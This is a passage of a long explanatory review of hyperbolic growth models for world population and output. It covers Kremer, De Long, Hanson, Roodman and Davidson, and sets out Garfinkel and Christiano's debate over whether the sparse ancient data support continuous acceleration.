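| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 | none given |

The model correctly predicts that Australia and Tasmania would stay close to their starting density, despite a hundredfold difference in land area, but it predicts less than a sixth of the actual density for the Americas. The constant is also a problem because it implies 3.35 percentage points of annual growth for each billion people, more than six times the slope in the regression on world population. With this constant, the Old World would have been growing by about 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have reached infinite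 population around 1573.

Kremer suggests that part of the mismatch comes from his starting figures. If the world had 10 million people in 10,000 BC instead of 4 million, and sub-Saharan Africa counts as a separate region, the predicted density for the Americas rises to about 0.2 people per square kilometre. Random events would also lower the constant that the model needs. The ranking is better evidence for his theory than the predicted densities are.

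But a large landmass has advantages besides a large population. Eurasia had more plants and animals suitable for farming, and it stretches from east to west. Birchenall therefore argues that sub-Saharan Africa is a fairer comparison for the Americas. Both cross the equator, run from north to south and had few species suitable for farming.

In a preliminary paper, he finds that Africa had a larger and faster-growing population than the Americas after agriculture began, but no better technology. Teotihuacán, in Mexico, was among the ten largest cities in the world in AD 400, while by his account there were no large cities south of the Sahara when Europeans arrived. Africa also had some contact with Eurasia, which should have helped its technology advance.

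Birchenall also uses genetic diversity to argue that Africa had the largest or oldest population before farming, although farming began later there than elsewhere. This evidence is weaker, because migrations and past population crashes also affect genetic diversity. But the comparison after the start of farming doesn't depend on genetics, and it suggests that geography, or some other difference between regions, could explain much of Kremer's ranking. With only five regions, there is no good way to separate these explanations.

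### How much early growth came from new ideas

In Kremer's model, population can grow only if technology improves. Garfinkel doubts that innovation was so important before modern times. After reading about China between about AD 200 and 1800, he concludes that much of its growth came from new crops, including fast-ripening rice from Champa (in present-day Vietnam) and later plants from the Americas. Farmers also drained marshes and terraced hills, and expanding markets let people make better use of what they had. New machines and better farming methods seem to have mattered less.

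How damaging this is depends on what counts as technology. In comments on Garfinkel's post, Roodman points out that economists normally use the word for everything that affects how much a society produces from given inputs, including its institutions and culture. A larger population might also try more institutions and cultural practices, and others could copy the successful ones.

That answer works for a new variety of rice, which any farmer can grow once the seeds and the knowledge arrive. It works less well for draining a marsh, which adds to the land that Kremer's equation holds fixed. American crops reached China because ships had begun to cross the Pacific and Atlantic, and the crops could be introduced only once. If "technology" covers every cause of higher output, the equation Y = A·p^α becomes true by definition, but the claim that A grows faster when there are more people still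 needs evidence.

Garfinkel casts doubt on this claim with a thought experiment. He imagines the world of 10,000 BC with its stone tools but today's population, on a planet large enough to feed everyone. If ideas get even slightly harder to find as technology advances, these hunter-gatherers should innovate faster than we do, because they have as many potential inventors and easier discoveries left to make. Most people would expect the lack of writing, schools and laboratories to matter more. Kremer could reply that these belong in g, the inventiveness of each person, which he accepts varies with institutions. But if g rose greatly over history, population explains only part of the acceleration.

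In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones (1999) attempts to measure that part. His model uses an idea equation like the general one above, but counts only the people who work on new ideas. Their share of the workforce depends on how much of the economy's output goes to inventors, through prizes, patronage, patents or other property rights.

In his simulation, the number of new ideas per year rises about 110,000-fold between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century. He divides this into three factors that multiply together:

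- 108 from the larger population
- 4 from the help that earlier discoveries give to later ones
- 245 from better rewards for inventors

On a logarithmic scale, population accounts for about 40% of the increase and property rights for nearly half. However, Jones introduces changes in property rights, together with temporary shocks such as wars and famines, to make the simulation match the population data exactly. The factor of 245 therefore also includes the effect of any other cause of innovation that the model leaves out, such as the growth of science.

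Jones concludes that something like an industrial revolution was inevitable under a range of plausible settings of the model, but that its date was not. In the model, it would have come more than 300 years later without the twentieth century's improvements in property rights. Kremer's feedback is therefore still one important cause of accelerating growth, but a forecaster who knew only the size of the population could easily have been wrong about the date by centuries.

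### Why the full model has no singularity

The simple model assumes that population adjusts immediately to any improvement in technology. This is a reasonable approximation when technology improves by a tiny fraction of a percent each year. It can't hold near the singularity, where population would have to grow at an unlimited rate.

In the full model, Kremer makes population growth depend on income. When people are very poor, deaths exceed births and population shrinks. As income rises, population growth increases to a maximum and then falls. He cites several reasons for the fall, including that higher wages make the time spent raising children more costly and that parents may choose to have fewer children and educate them better.

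While population is small, technology improves slowly and population keeps up with it, so income stays close to subsistence. As population grows, technology improves faster. Population must then also grow faster to hold income down, but it does so only if people are somewhat better off, so income rises slowly.

Eventually technology improves so fast that population cannot keep pace even at its maximum growth rate. Income then rises quickly, people have fewer children, and population growth declines. This is the demographic transition, the change from high to low birth and death rates.

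Kremer's regression can be used to estimate roughly when this should happen. If the population growth needed to hold income down rises by half a percentage point per billion people, it passes the actual peak of 2.1% a year when population reaches 4 billion, only a few years after the peak occurred. The agreement is encouraging, but it isn't an independent prediction because both numbers come partly from the same decades.

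Because the population growth rate has a maximum, population can't grow faster than exponentially for long, and it never becomes infinite at a finite date. Technology never becomes infinite at a finite date either, provided φ is no greater than 1. The long-run outcome depends on φ and on how many children rich people have. If φ = 1, technology settles into exponential growth when population levels off, but accelerates forever without a singularity when population keeps growing.

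If φ is below 1, technology can keep growing at a steady percentage rate only while population grows. With Kremer's values of φ = 0.4 and ψ = 1.2, population growth of 1% a year sustains technology growth of 2%, and growth of 0.5% sustains 1%. Once population stops growing, technology still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year. The same equations that yield hyperbolic growth for the past therefore predict a slowdown after the demographic transition, unless something other than population growth increases research effort, as in models where AI systems do the inventing.

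## Hyperbolic fits to world output and to technologies

World population stopped following a hyperbola when people began to have fewer children, but economic output kept growing. Economists therefore tried fitting accelerating curves to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In these models, output feeds back into growth through investment in machines, education and research. Nobody measured world output before modern times, so researchers first had to estimate it.

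### De Long's million-year series

World output is population multiplied by income per person. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, De Long (1998) took the population figures from Kremer. For income between 1820 and 1992, he used the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. For earlier dates, he inferred income from population growth.

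From the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, population growth and income per person rose together. Each additional percentage point of yearly population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. De Long took this to be Malthus's mechanism, in which better-fed populations grow faster, and used the relationship to estimate incomes in the distant past. The method gives an income of about $340 a year when population was almost constant, and about $117 more when it grew by 0.1% a year.

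De Long calculates his output figures for years before 1820 entirely from population and its growth rate. Between one million BC and 1700, his estimate of income per person less than doubles, while population rises almost 5,000-fold. Any hyperbolic growth in this part of the series therefore mostly repeats the pattern in Kremer's population data.

De Long also adjusted for new goods. Someone with an average income today would be much worse off if they could buy only the kinds of things that existed in 1800, but Maddison's method doesn't account for that difference. De Long estimated that three-quarters of present spending is on goods that didn't exist then. He therefore multiplied growth since 1800 by four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. His table also includes a series without this adjustment and one that holds income constant before 1500.

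| Year | Preferred series (billion 1990 dollars) | Without new-goods adjustment | Constant income before 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 0.37 | 1.38 | 0.46 |
| AD 1 | 18.5 | 68.7 | 19.5 |
| 1000 | 35.3 | 131 | 30.4 |
| 1500 | 58.7 | 218 | 48.7 |
| 1800 | 175 | 650 | 189 |
| 1900 | 1,103 | 2,052 | 1,103 |
| 2000 | 41,017 | 38,282 | 41,017 |

Output grows 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 with the adjustment and 59-fold without it. Roodman objects that goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800, so an adjustment that starts in 1800 exaggerates the acceleration.

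Maddison's later income estimates for earlier centuries provide a check on the backward calculation. He estimated that income fell slightly from $467 in AD 1 to $453 in 1000, then rose to $566 by 1500. De Long's method gives $404, $494 and $512 for the same years, so it puts most of the rise before 1000, when Maddison has income falling. Roodman also doubts the reasoning behind the method, because people in the nineteenth century were escaping Malthusian limits, and the link between income and population growth may have been quite different while those limits still held.

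When Equitable Growth reprinted the paper in 2014, De Long called the income figures "largely-Malthusian" and wrote that his thinking on a number of issues had changed. There are few alternative estimates. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) identifies only De Long's series and Maddison's project as serious attempts to estimate world output over the long run. Both rely on McEvedy and Jones's historical atlas for much of their early population data, so they aren't independent.

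### Hanson's sequence of exponential phases

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson used De Long's preferred series to argue that history consists of a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last, rather than a single hyperbolic curve.

He replaced De Long's oldest population figures with about 10,000 people in two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC, which gave him 54 data points. Roodman doubts both replacements. The first comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of people alive today, and those ancestors may have been a small part of the population at the time. The second comes from a calculation that seems to contain an arithmetic error, because its figures for land area and density multiply to 9.65 million people.

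Hanson's simplest model sums several exponential curves. All of them exist from the beginning, but the faster-growing ones start tiny. Farming, for example, can grow for thousands of years inside a hunting economy before it visibly affects the total. Once it becomes the largest part, the whole economy grows at farming's rate.

A sum of four exponentials fitted the series with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. This comparison favours Hanson less than it appears to, because four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three. One of the four exponentials, with a doubling time of 58 years, also matched no recognisable period. Hanson thought it was probably there to smooth the change from farming to industry.

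He preferred a version with three phases and a formula that allows a transition to be sudden or gradual. Two phases of size x and y combine as

(x^c + y^c)^(1/c)

With c = 1 this is ordinary addition. A larger c makes the switch more abrupt, and a c close to zero stretches it out. Hanson estimated c = 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. He attributed the difference to farmers and hunters competing for the same land, while farming and industry helped each other.

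| Phase | Doubling time | When it became the largest | Doublings of output during the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

World output grew about 250 times as fast in the farming phase as in the hunting phase, and about 140 times as fast in the industrial phase as in the farming phase. Hanson also found that growth in the hunting phase was about 150 times as fast as the earlier growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years. If the next phase is faster than the industrial phase by one of these factors, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

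Hanson estimated the date in a similar way, by assuming that the industrial phase lasts for as many doublings of output as an earlier phase did. In his preferred version, the next phase should have begun in 1976 or 1996. The four-curve version gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, or 2162 if the brain phase is the guide, and its estimates of the next doubling time range from 18 days to four years. Hanson concluded only that a change might come within a century, which is about as much as two or three earlier transitions can support.

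The forecast of doublings in weeks starts from an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, which is itself an extrapolation, since the world has never grown that fast. In the formula, the growth rate at a crossover is the average of the two phases' rates, which gives about 5.5% a year in 2020. In Roodman's figures, growth was about 3.5% a year between 2010 and 2019, or 4.2% if De Long's adjustment for new goods continues at its average rate.

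Over a long enough period, Hanson's steps resemble a hyperbola. Output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting phase, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times. Output doubled 7.6 times during the farming phase, and the growth rate then doubled 7.2 times. A smooth curve through the steps would therefore have a growth exponent b of about 0.9. Roodman points out that an endless series of such phases would also reach infinity at a finite date. Hanson thought an endless series unreasonable and asked only whether there might be one more phase.

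If growth is hyperbolic, its rate should keep rising, so a century of steady growth counts against the hyperbolic model. In Hanson's model, steady growth is normal once a phase is established and says little about whether a faster phase is coming.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman built a new output series using Maddison's estimates of world income for AD 1, 1000, 1500 and later dates. For 10,000 BC he assumed subsistence at $400 a year. He filled in the remaining dates before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population.

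Roodman's series has 21 points from 10,000 BC to 1400. Only two use an income estimate from Maddison, one uses the subsistence assumption, and he interpolated income for the other 18. As a result, world income falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer. The next section discusses Garfinkel's argument that such early figures are too unreliable for this kind of inference.

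In the notation used so far, Roodman's equation is

dY = (a·Y^(1+b) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·Y^(1+b/2)·dW

The first term represents hyperbolic growth. The second allows for a constant yearly loss as machines wear out and people forget skills, since δ turns out to be negative. In the last term, dW is a random shock at every instant, and σ sets the size of the shocks.

Roodman added the shocks so that chance events would have the lasting effects that Kremer's regression left out. He simulated twenty histories with the same constants and starting point in 10,000 BC. Output reached infinity by 3000 BC in one of them, but still hadn't by AD 5000 in others. The shocks also help with unevenly spaced data, because they allow a wider range of outcomes over 5,000 years than over nine. Roodman also hoped they would make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

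Roodman chose the exact form of the random term partly for mathematical convenience. This form makes the shocks a larger share of output as the economy grows. With the constants he estimated, a typical yearly shock is about 0.5% of output in 10,000 BC and 10% in 2019. The 2019 figure is far too high, since in his own data the yearly change in world output since 1950 has stayed between a fall of 0.7% and a rise of 7.3%. He acknowledges that his equation may misjudge how random history is.

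### The exponent and the date

For output since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated b = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of the economy should take about 68% as long as the one before. In projections from 2019 output, the median date of infinite output is 2047, and Open Philanthropy gives a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way.

That range covers uncertainty about where the median lies, assuming that the equation is right. The probability that output never becomes infinite, 1 in 10^69, rests on the same assumption. The equation's randomness therefore did not soften the prediction. But the forecast is much more likely to fail because the equation stops applying, a possibility the figure can't include.

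With Roodman's constants, an economy as large as the world's in 2019 should grow by about 7% a year. The time left before a hyperbola reaches infinity is 1/(b × growth rate), or about 25 years at that rate, which roughly gives the 2047 date. Actual growth over the previous decade was 3.5% a year, which with the same b gives 52 years, or a date in the early 2070s. The 2047 date is therefore about half as far away because the equation predicts growth about twice as fast as the actual rate.

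The date also depends on which observations go into the fit.

| Data | Observations | Growth exponent b | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one million BC, yearly after 1950 | 100 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From one million BC, mostly every ten years after 1950 | 38 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BC, yearly after 1950 | 97 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BC, mostly every ten years after 1950 | 35 | 0.55 | 2047 |

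Roodman mildly prefers the last row. Starting in 10,000 BC avoids the period before people had language, when ideas must have spread very differently. Using fewer recent observations reduces the effect of short booms and recessions, which can make b look smaller than it is. Both reasons are sensible, but switching between yearly and ten-year data moves the date by 19 years in one case and 26 in the other, both more than the 16-year confidence range.

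The starting date matters even more for the past. In the preferred fit, an economy that starts in 10,000 BC is practically certain to take off, whereas in the first row's fit, one that starts in one million BC has a 98% chance of never taking off. Roodman suggests that humanity may have been very lucky or that the model leaves out something important, and he is sure that it leaves some things out.

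Other changes to the data had smaller effects. Lowering all the early figures moved the median to 2050, and raising them all moved it to 2043. This suggests that errors in the same direction matter little, but it doesn't test cases where one ancient figure is too high and the next too low. With data ending in 2000, switching from Roodman's series to De Long's moved the date from 2031 to 2022.

### How surprising was recent growth?

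To see which periods broke with the past, Roodman fitted his model only to the data before a given date and simulated what should come next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier surprises. All four values since 1990 were low relative to the simulations.

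High and low results come in runs, whereas they would be scattered at random if the equation were right. A statistical test on the preferred fit rejects the hypothesis that they are independent. During the industrial revolution the economy accelerated more suddenly than the equation allows, and since then it has accelerated too little to fit the equation.

Roodman's data clearly reject exponential growth at a single rate since 10,000 BC. That hypothesis is easy to reject, however, because early doublings took thousands of years and the latest took 19. He did not test whether the data also reject a sequence of exponential phases like Hanson's, which could explain both the jump in the nineteenth century and the steadier growth afterwards.

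### What Roodman makes of the infinity

Besides fitting the data, Roodman argues that accelerating growth follows naturally from standard economics. In Solow's growth model, the economy settles into steady growth because Solow assumes that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. If richer societies can also invest in technology and the workforce, the economy no longer settles into steady growth.

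In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Investment in the next generation is four times as large, which takes each input from 2 to 6. Output becomes 6 × 6 = 36, a ninefold increase, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

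Because such models tend to explode or decay, Roodman takes the infinity as a sign of instability rather than a forecast. He also simulated an economy that uses up its natural resources as it produces. Output took off as before, then collapsed to almost nothing when the resources ran out. If the long-run pattern continues upwards, he considers AI the most plausible cause.

He offers the model as a check on the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. It is useful because it shows that steady growth also needs an explanation. But the instability depends on every important input responding to output, and since birth rates fell, the number of workers no longer responds as it once did.

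Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson asked in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) whether world output might grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. This is a more useful question than when output becomes infinite, because a real economy could grow that fast. On Roodman's curve, growth passes 30% a year about six years before the singularity.

Davidson agrees with Kremer that falling birth rates broke the feedback between output and ideas. AI that could replace human workers would restore it, since an economy can use its output to build more computers. Growth would then speed up again, unless a few tasks that machines can't do hold back everything else, or ideas become harder to find too quickly. He judges explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. The forecast depends on AI being able to replace workers, which the historical curve can't establish.

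### Direct measurements of technology

Data on technologies can help where economic records are missing, because engineers can measure what a machine does. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tested the common belief that information technology improves exponentially. The belief comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

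Nagy and colleagues used six series that Koh and Magee had collected in 2006, covering information storage, bandwidth and the speed of computation. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. Nagy and colleagues could reject exponential growth in every case, but not superexponential growth with shrinking doubling times.

This is good evidence against a constant rate over the whole period, but weaker evidence for a hyperbola. Failing to reject a curve doesn't confirm it, and not every superexponential curve has a singularity. The six series also overlap in what they measure. Better electronics improved storage, communication and computing together, so the series aren't six separate tests.

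*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), by contrast, concludes that individual technologies improve exponentially, at constant yearly rates, and cites many studies in support. These include Koh and Magee's 2006 paper, although Nagy and colleagues used its data to reject exponential growth.

Both findings could be right if newer technologies improve faster than the ones they replace. A measure of computing speed that starts in the nineteenth century has to include mechanical calculators as well as electronic chips. Each technology might improve at its own constant rate, while growth in the combined series speeds up whenever a faster-improving technology takes over. That would be Hanson's pattern on a smaller scale, and the acceleration would continue only as long as people kept finding technologies that improve even faster.

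Under Wright's law, a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If production grows exponentially, cost falls exponentially over time, as in a generalised version of Moore's law. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that the two laws predicted costs almost equally well.

If Wright's law is correct and production starts to double more and more quickly, costs will fall at an accelerating rate even though people learn from production just as they did before. Faster economic growth and faster technological progress would then be two measurements of the same acceleration.

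### Ideas that combine with other ideas

Some models produce hyperbolic growth without including population. In these models, a new idea combines old ones, as a car combines an engine with a carriage. The number of possible pairs among n ideas is n(n − 1)/2, which roughly quadruples when n doubles.

Suppose each year one pair of existing ideas in 10,000 leads to a useful new idea. With 100 ideas there are 4,950 pairs, which produce about half a new idea per year, so the stock grows by 0.5%. With 200 ideas there are 19,900 pairs, which produce about two new ideas per year, so the stock grows by 1%. Doubling the number of ideas doubles the growth rate, so growth is hyperbolic with b = 1. If each new idea needs three old ones, b is 2. If combinations of any size can work, the number of possibilities grows faster than any fixed power of n.

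These results come from counting combinations, not from historical data. They depend on the success rate staying at one pair in 10,000 a year. The rate might fall because most later combinations are useless. It will also fall if people don't have time to try them all, since doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs to test. If the number of tests a year is fixed and each has the same chance of success, the same number of new ideas arrives every year and growth is linear.

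In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that growth is eventually limited by the capacity to develop ideas into something usable, rather than by a shortage of possible ideas. Leaving population out of a growth equation therefore doesn't remove the need for researchers. For hyperbolic growth to continue, testing has to increase as fast as the number of possible ideas.

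## How few independent observations history provides

Kremer fitted his line to 37 intervals of population growth, and Roodman fitted his equation to between 35 and 100 values of world output. Those would be good samples if every value added new information, but most of the early ones don't. Scholars interpolated some of them, copied others from older books and guessed the rest.

Ben Garfinkel examined the sources behind several such datasets for *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* to test the claim that the growth rate has risen with the size of the economy ever since farming began. He found very little support for it. He accepts that growth sped up greatly in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single change from slow to fast growth, which he calls a phase transition, explains the evidence at least as well as ten thousand years of acceleration.

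### Where the ancient figures come from

Some ancient states counted their people (Open Philanthropy cites China and Rome), but most of the world left no counts. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier.

The population figures themselves seem to come from a rule of thumb. Kremer's table gives 7 million people in 4000 BC, 14 million in 3000 BC, 27 million in 2000 BC and 50 million in 1000 BC, which is almost what you would get by assuming that population doubled every thousand years. They enter a regression as four observations, but they may contain little more information than a starting value and an assumed doubling time.

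The record is even thinner before 10,000 BC, a period that makes up about 99% of a series starting in one million BC. According to Hanson (2000), Kremer and De Long both relied on three estimates by Deevey for that period.

De Long reused Kremer's population figures and Hanson reused De Long's output series, so their agreement that growth sped up is weak confirmation. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also calls the incomes in De Long's series "crude estimates", though plausible ones.

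Fitting growth models to this data also risks circularity. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to Garfinkel, agrees that much of the historical data is made up, and adds that the guesses often reflect the ideas of whoever made them about how populations grow. If a historian used a smooth accelerating curve to fill gaps in the data, a model with the same shape will fit those estimates well.

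Whether population growth accelerated before modern times can depend on a single uncertain estimate. Kremer's table gives a world population of 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. With these figures, average growth rose from about 0.04% a year before AD 1 to about 0.06% a year between AD 1 and 1500. If the population in AD 1 was one and a half times as large, average growth instead fell from about 0.04% to about 0.03% a year.

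| Period | Growth per year if 170 million in AD 1 | Growth per year if 255 million in AD 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037% | 0.042% |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 0.061% | 0.034% |

Growth sped up by more than half if the lower figure is used, but slowed down if the higher one is. An error of that size is quite possible, since Johansen and Sornette use 300 million for about the same date.

Christiano makes a similar calculation. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by 13,000, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have been slower then. But if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is much more plausible. He thinks the figure for AD 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and he provisionally accepts that we can't tell from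 the data whether growth accelerated between the start of farming and 1500.

### How one jump passes for continuous acceleration

Even with perfect data, the fitted exponent could mislead. Garfinkel points out that if an economy doesn't grow at all before 1700 and grows by a steady 2% a year afterwards, a regression will usually give b above zero. A positive b is the sign of hyperbolic growth, but this economy grows exponentially after a single jump in its growth rate and has no singularity.

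To see how this happens, suppose the economy has size 1 until 1700 and then doubles every 35 years. The table divides this history into seven intervals. Its fitted column gives the values of a·Y^b, with a and b chosen to minimize the squared errors.

| Period | Size at start | Actual growth per year | Fitted growth per year | Actual minus fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1500 | 1 | 0% | 0.78% | −0.78 |
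| 1500–1600 | 1 | 0% | 0.78% | −0.78 |
| 1600–1700 | 1 | 0% | 0.78% | −0.78 |
| 1700–1735 | 1 | 2% | 0.78% | +1.22 |
| 1735–1770 | 2 | 2% | 1.12% | +0.88 |
| 1770–1805 | 4 | 2% | 1.61% | +0.39 |
| 1805–1840 | 8 | 2% | 2.32% | −0.32 |

The best fit has b = 0.53, which is close to Roodman's 0.55 for world output only by coincidence. The economy is small in all the slow periods and large in most of the fast ones, so in the formula, the difference in growth comes from size. By 1840 the economy has reached size 16. At that size the formula gives growth of 3.3% a year and a singularity 57 years later, in 1897, but the real economy keeps growing by 2% a year.

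Interpolation makes this worse. Suppose someone fills in the flat period with a value every thirty years, so that it contributes ten intervals instead of three. The added values provide no new information about the years before 1700, but they raise b to 0.87 and move the singularity to about 1867.

Weighting each interval by its length avoids this error, because ten short intervals then count as much as three long ones. The basic ambiguity remains, since the formula still can't represent a jump.

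### Leaving out the modern period

If growth was hyperbolic all along, b should already be above zero in the data from before the jump. Garfinkel fitted the formula to population figures starting in 10,000 BC and added later dates one at a time. He found that b was not significantly above zero until the data extended to about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval for b ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

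That interval excludes b = 1, the value Kremer's simple model predicts. It includes exponential growth, but also b = 0.4, which would still produce a singularity. So the result is better described as a failure to find acceleration than as evidence that there was none.

When Garfinkel gave longer intervals more weight, b was significantly above zero for most of the range of end dates. But this depended mainly on the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC, over which Kremer's table has population rising from 4 to 5 million. Without that interval, b was again not significantly different from zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution. The case that growth accelerated among farmers therefore rests largely on two guesses about population around the start of farming.

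Garfinkel also compared the curves directly and found that an exponential fitted the population figures from 5000 BC until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution better than a hyperbola with b = 1. When he included 10,000 BC, both fitted about equally badly. He puts little weight on any of these results because he considers many of the figures close to armchair guesses.

Archaeology offers population figures that don't come from the same books. Researchers can radiocarbon-date human remains, charcoal and other finds, count how many come from each period, and treat a rise in the number as a sign of a larger population. They have to correct the counts because older material is more likely to have disappeared.

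In most of the published graphs that Garfinkel examined, population rises sharply within a fairly short period and then stays flat or falls. The papers often attribute the rise to the start of intensive farming in the region. Over the few thousand years around each rise, population grew at about the same rate as in standard estimates for AD 1 to 1500. This pattern looks more like a series of separate jumps than a smooth hyperbola.

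But Christiano doubts that the method can track growth while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. A settled village may leave more datable material than a wandering band of the same size. He also says that a continuous process with large random shocks produces graphs like these, and that people easily see two separate curves in them. Garfinkel puts the chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for deciding between the two accounts at about one in three.

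Genetic data are less helpful, because the "effective population size" that geneticists estimate from the diversity of people alive today can fall while the actual population rises. One commenter on Garfinkel's post gives the example of a tribe with better farming that wipes out and replaces a distant one. The population may then grow quickly while much of the genetic diversity disappears.

### Counting what remains

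There has been only one world economy, and its regions exchanged crops, tools and diseases, so they don't provide many separate histories. The historical record contains two large increases in the world economy's growth rate, one around the start of farming and one around the Industrial Revolution. Hanson's account adds a third, the much earlier appearance of humans, for which the numbers are even less reliable.

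How much evidence the rest of the record adds depends on whether one measures it in years or in doublings of the economy. Every century should get equal weight if one expects accelerations to arrive at random over the years, but every doubling should if one expects them to arrive once every few doublings. Christiano gives doublings equal weight because in a hyperbolic model the time until growth speeds up is a small multiple of the current doubling time.

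World population has doubled about 11 times since 10,000 BC. The years since 1500 make up only 4% of that period but contain 39% of the doublings. Christiano therefore thinks that the worst data cover the less important part of the record, and that discarding them removes only one of several reasons to believe in acceleration.

This is a fair defence of hyperbolic growth as a description of the past, but it does little to answer the objection that the sample is small. Eleven doublings give at most ten comparisons between one doubling and the next, and the early comparisons depend on the guesses described above. Counting by doublings also gives more weight to the slowdown since the late 1960s. Christiano acknowledges this and says that decades of slower growth should raise the estimated chance of stagnation.

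### The case for a smooth curve

Roodman first objects that Garfinkel tested the wrong hypothesis. Garfinkel's post defines hyperbolic growth as a growth rate proportional to size, which means b = 1. But any b above zero leads to a singularity, and Roodman's own estimate for output is only 0.55. Evidence against b = 1 counts against Kremer's simple model but does little to show whether growth was accelerating more slowly than that model predicts.

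Garfinkel accepted this and replied that, if the data were accurate, he would want the estimate of b for 5000 BC to 1700 not to be significantly below 0.5. The upper end of his interval for the data up to 1700 is about 0.5, so the result is borderline by his own standard.

Roodman also objects to how people judge a fit. If the model is only "population equals a curve plus an error", then every curve fits, because the error makes up the difference. Roodman remarks that even a curve shaped like the Manhattan skyline would fit. Comparing curves requires an assumption about the errors, usually that they are independent and come from the same probability distribution. A wrong curve tends to violate this assumption by being too high for a long stretch and then too low for another.

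In the seven-interval example, the errors are negative three times, then positive three times, then negative once. Someone who knew what to look for might suspect a jump. But four minuses and three pluses shuffled at random form three or fewer runs of the same sign one time in five. With so few points, no standard test would reject the hyperbola, even though the example was built so that the hyperbola is wrong.

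With his longer series, Roodman could reject the hypothesis that the errors in his model are independent. He therefore thinks that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, so the explicit statistics he asks for partly support Garfinkel. Roodman still wants an equation in which the current state of the economy produces those episodes, and Hanson's sum of exponentials doesn't provide one. Garfinkel answers that economists have written models that include a transition, such as one in which industry overtakes farming once technology has advanced far enough.

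Christiano defends the smooth curve as simpler than a model with three exponential phases. He also says the three-phase model fits terribly after 1500, the period with the best data, because growth kept speeding up for centuries instead of switching from one rate to another.

Garfinkel doesn't expect a transition to look so neat. New methods spread unevenly from country to country, and crops from the Americas gave population an unusual boost after 1500. He is confident that there was much more growth between 1500 and 1800 than between 1200 and 1500, but he is not confident about the shape of the curve. He recalls that as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

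Christiano also thinks that simple mechanisms predict acceleration. A civilisation with room to expand can grow in proportion to its size even if its technology never improves, which gives exponential growth. If expansion also improves its technology, the growth rate rises with size and growth becomes hyperbolic. This argument is more convincing for an economy with plenty of spare energy and materials than for farmers on a fixed amount of land.

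### Would the Industrial Revolution have happened anyway?

Population can't explain why industry began in Britain. Garfinkel notes that China had about 30 times as many people and comparably advanced technology, but economic historians usually find almost no technological progress there during the same period. Modern differences between countries are just as hard to explain by population. North and South Korea had much in common, yet South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history. If bad institutions can hold back one country for decades, some similar obstacle may have held back every country before 1700.

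He lists several such obstacles. Before industrialisation, people got nearly all their energy from plants, by eating them, feeding them to animals or burning them. Messages travelled no faster than a horse or a ship. Almost nobody had any education, and organised research played virtually no part in growth.

Christiano replies that a long list of things holding back growth makes a sudden transition less likely. If seven of them change at different times, total growth should rise gradually. A jump requires some reason for them to change together. Garfinkel answers that they plausibly did change together, because one change can set off another. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running.

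Anton Howes, another economic historian in the discussion, gives an account that could support either side. Each invention brings large gains at first and then smaller ones, as the tractor did once most farms had one. Total output appears to grow exponentially when many such gains come close together, and appears stagnant when they are far apart. Howes also notes that a great improvement in manufacturing around 1300 would barely have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming. Slow overall growth can therefore hide rapid progress in a small part of the economy.

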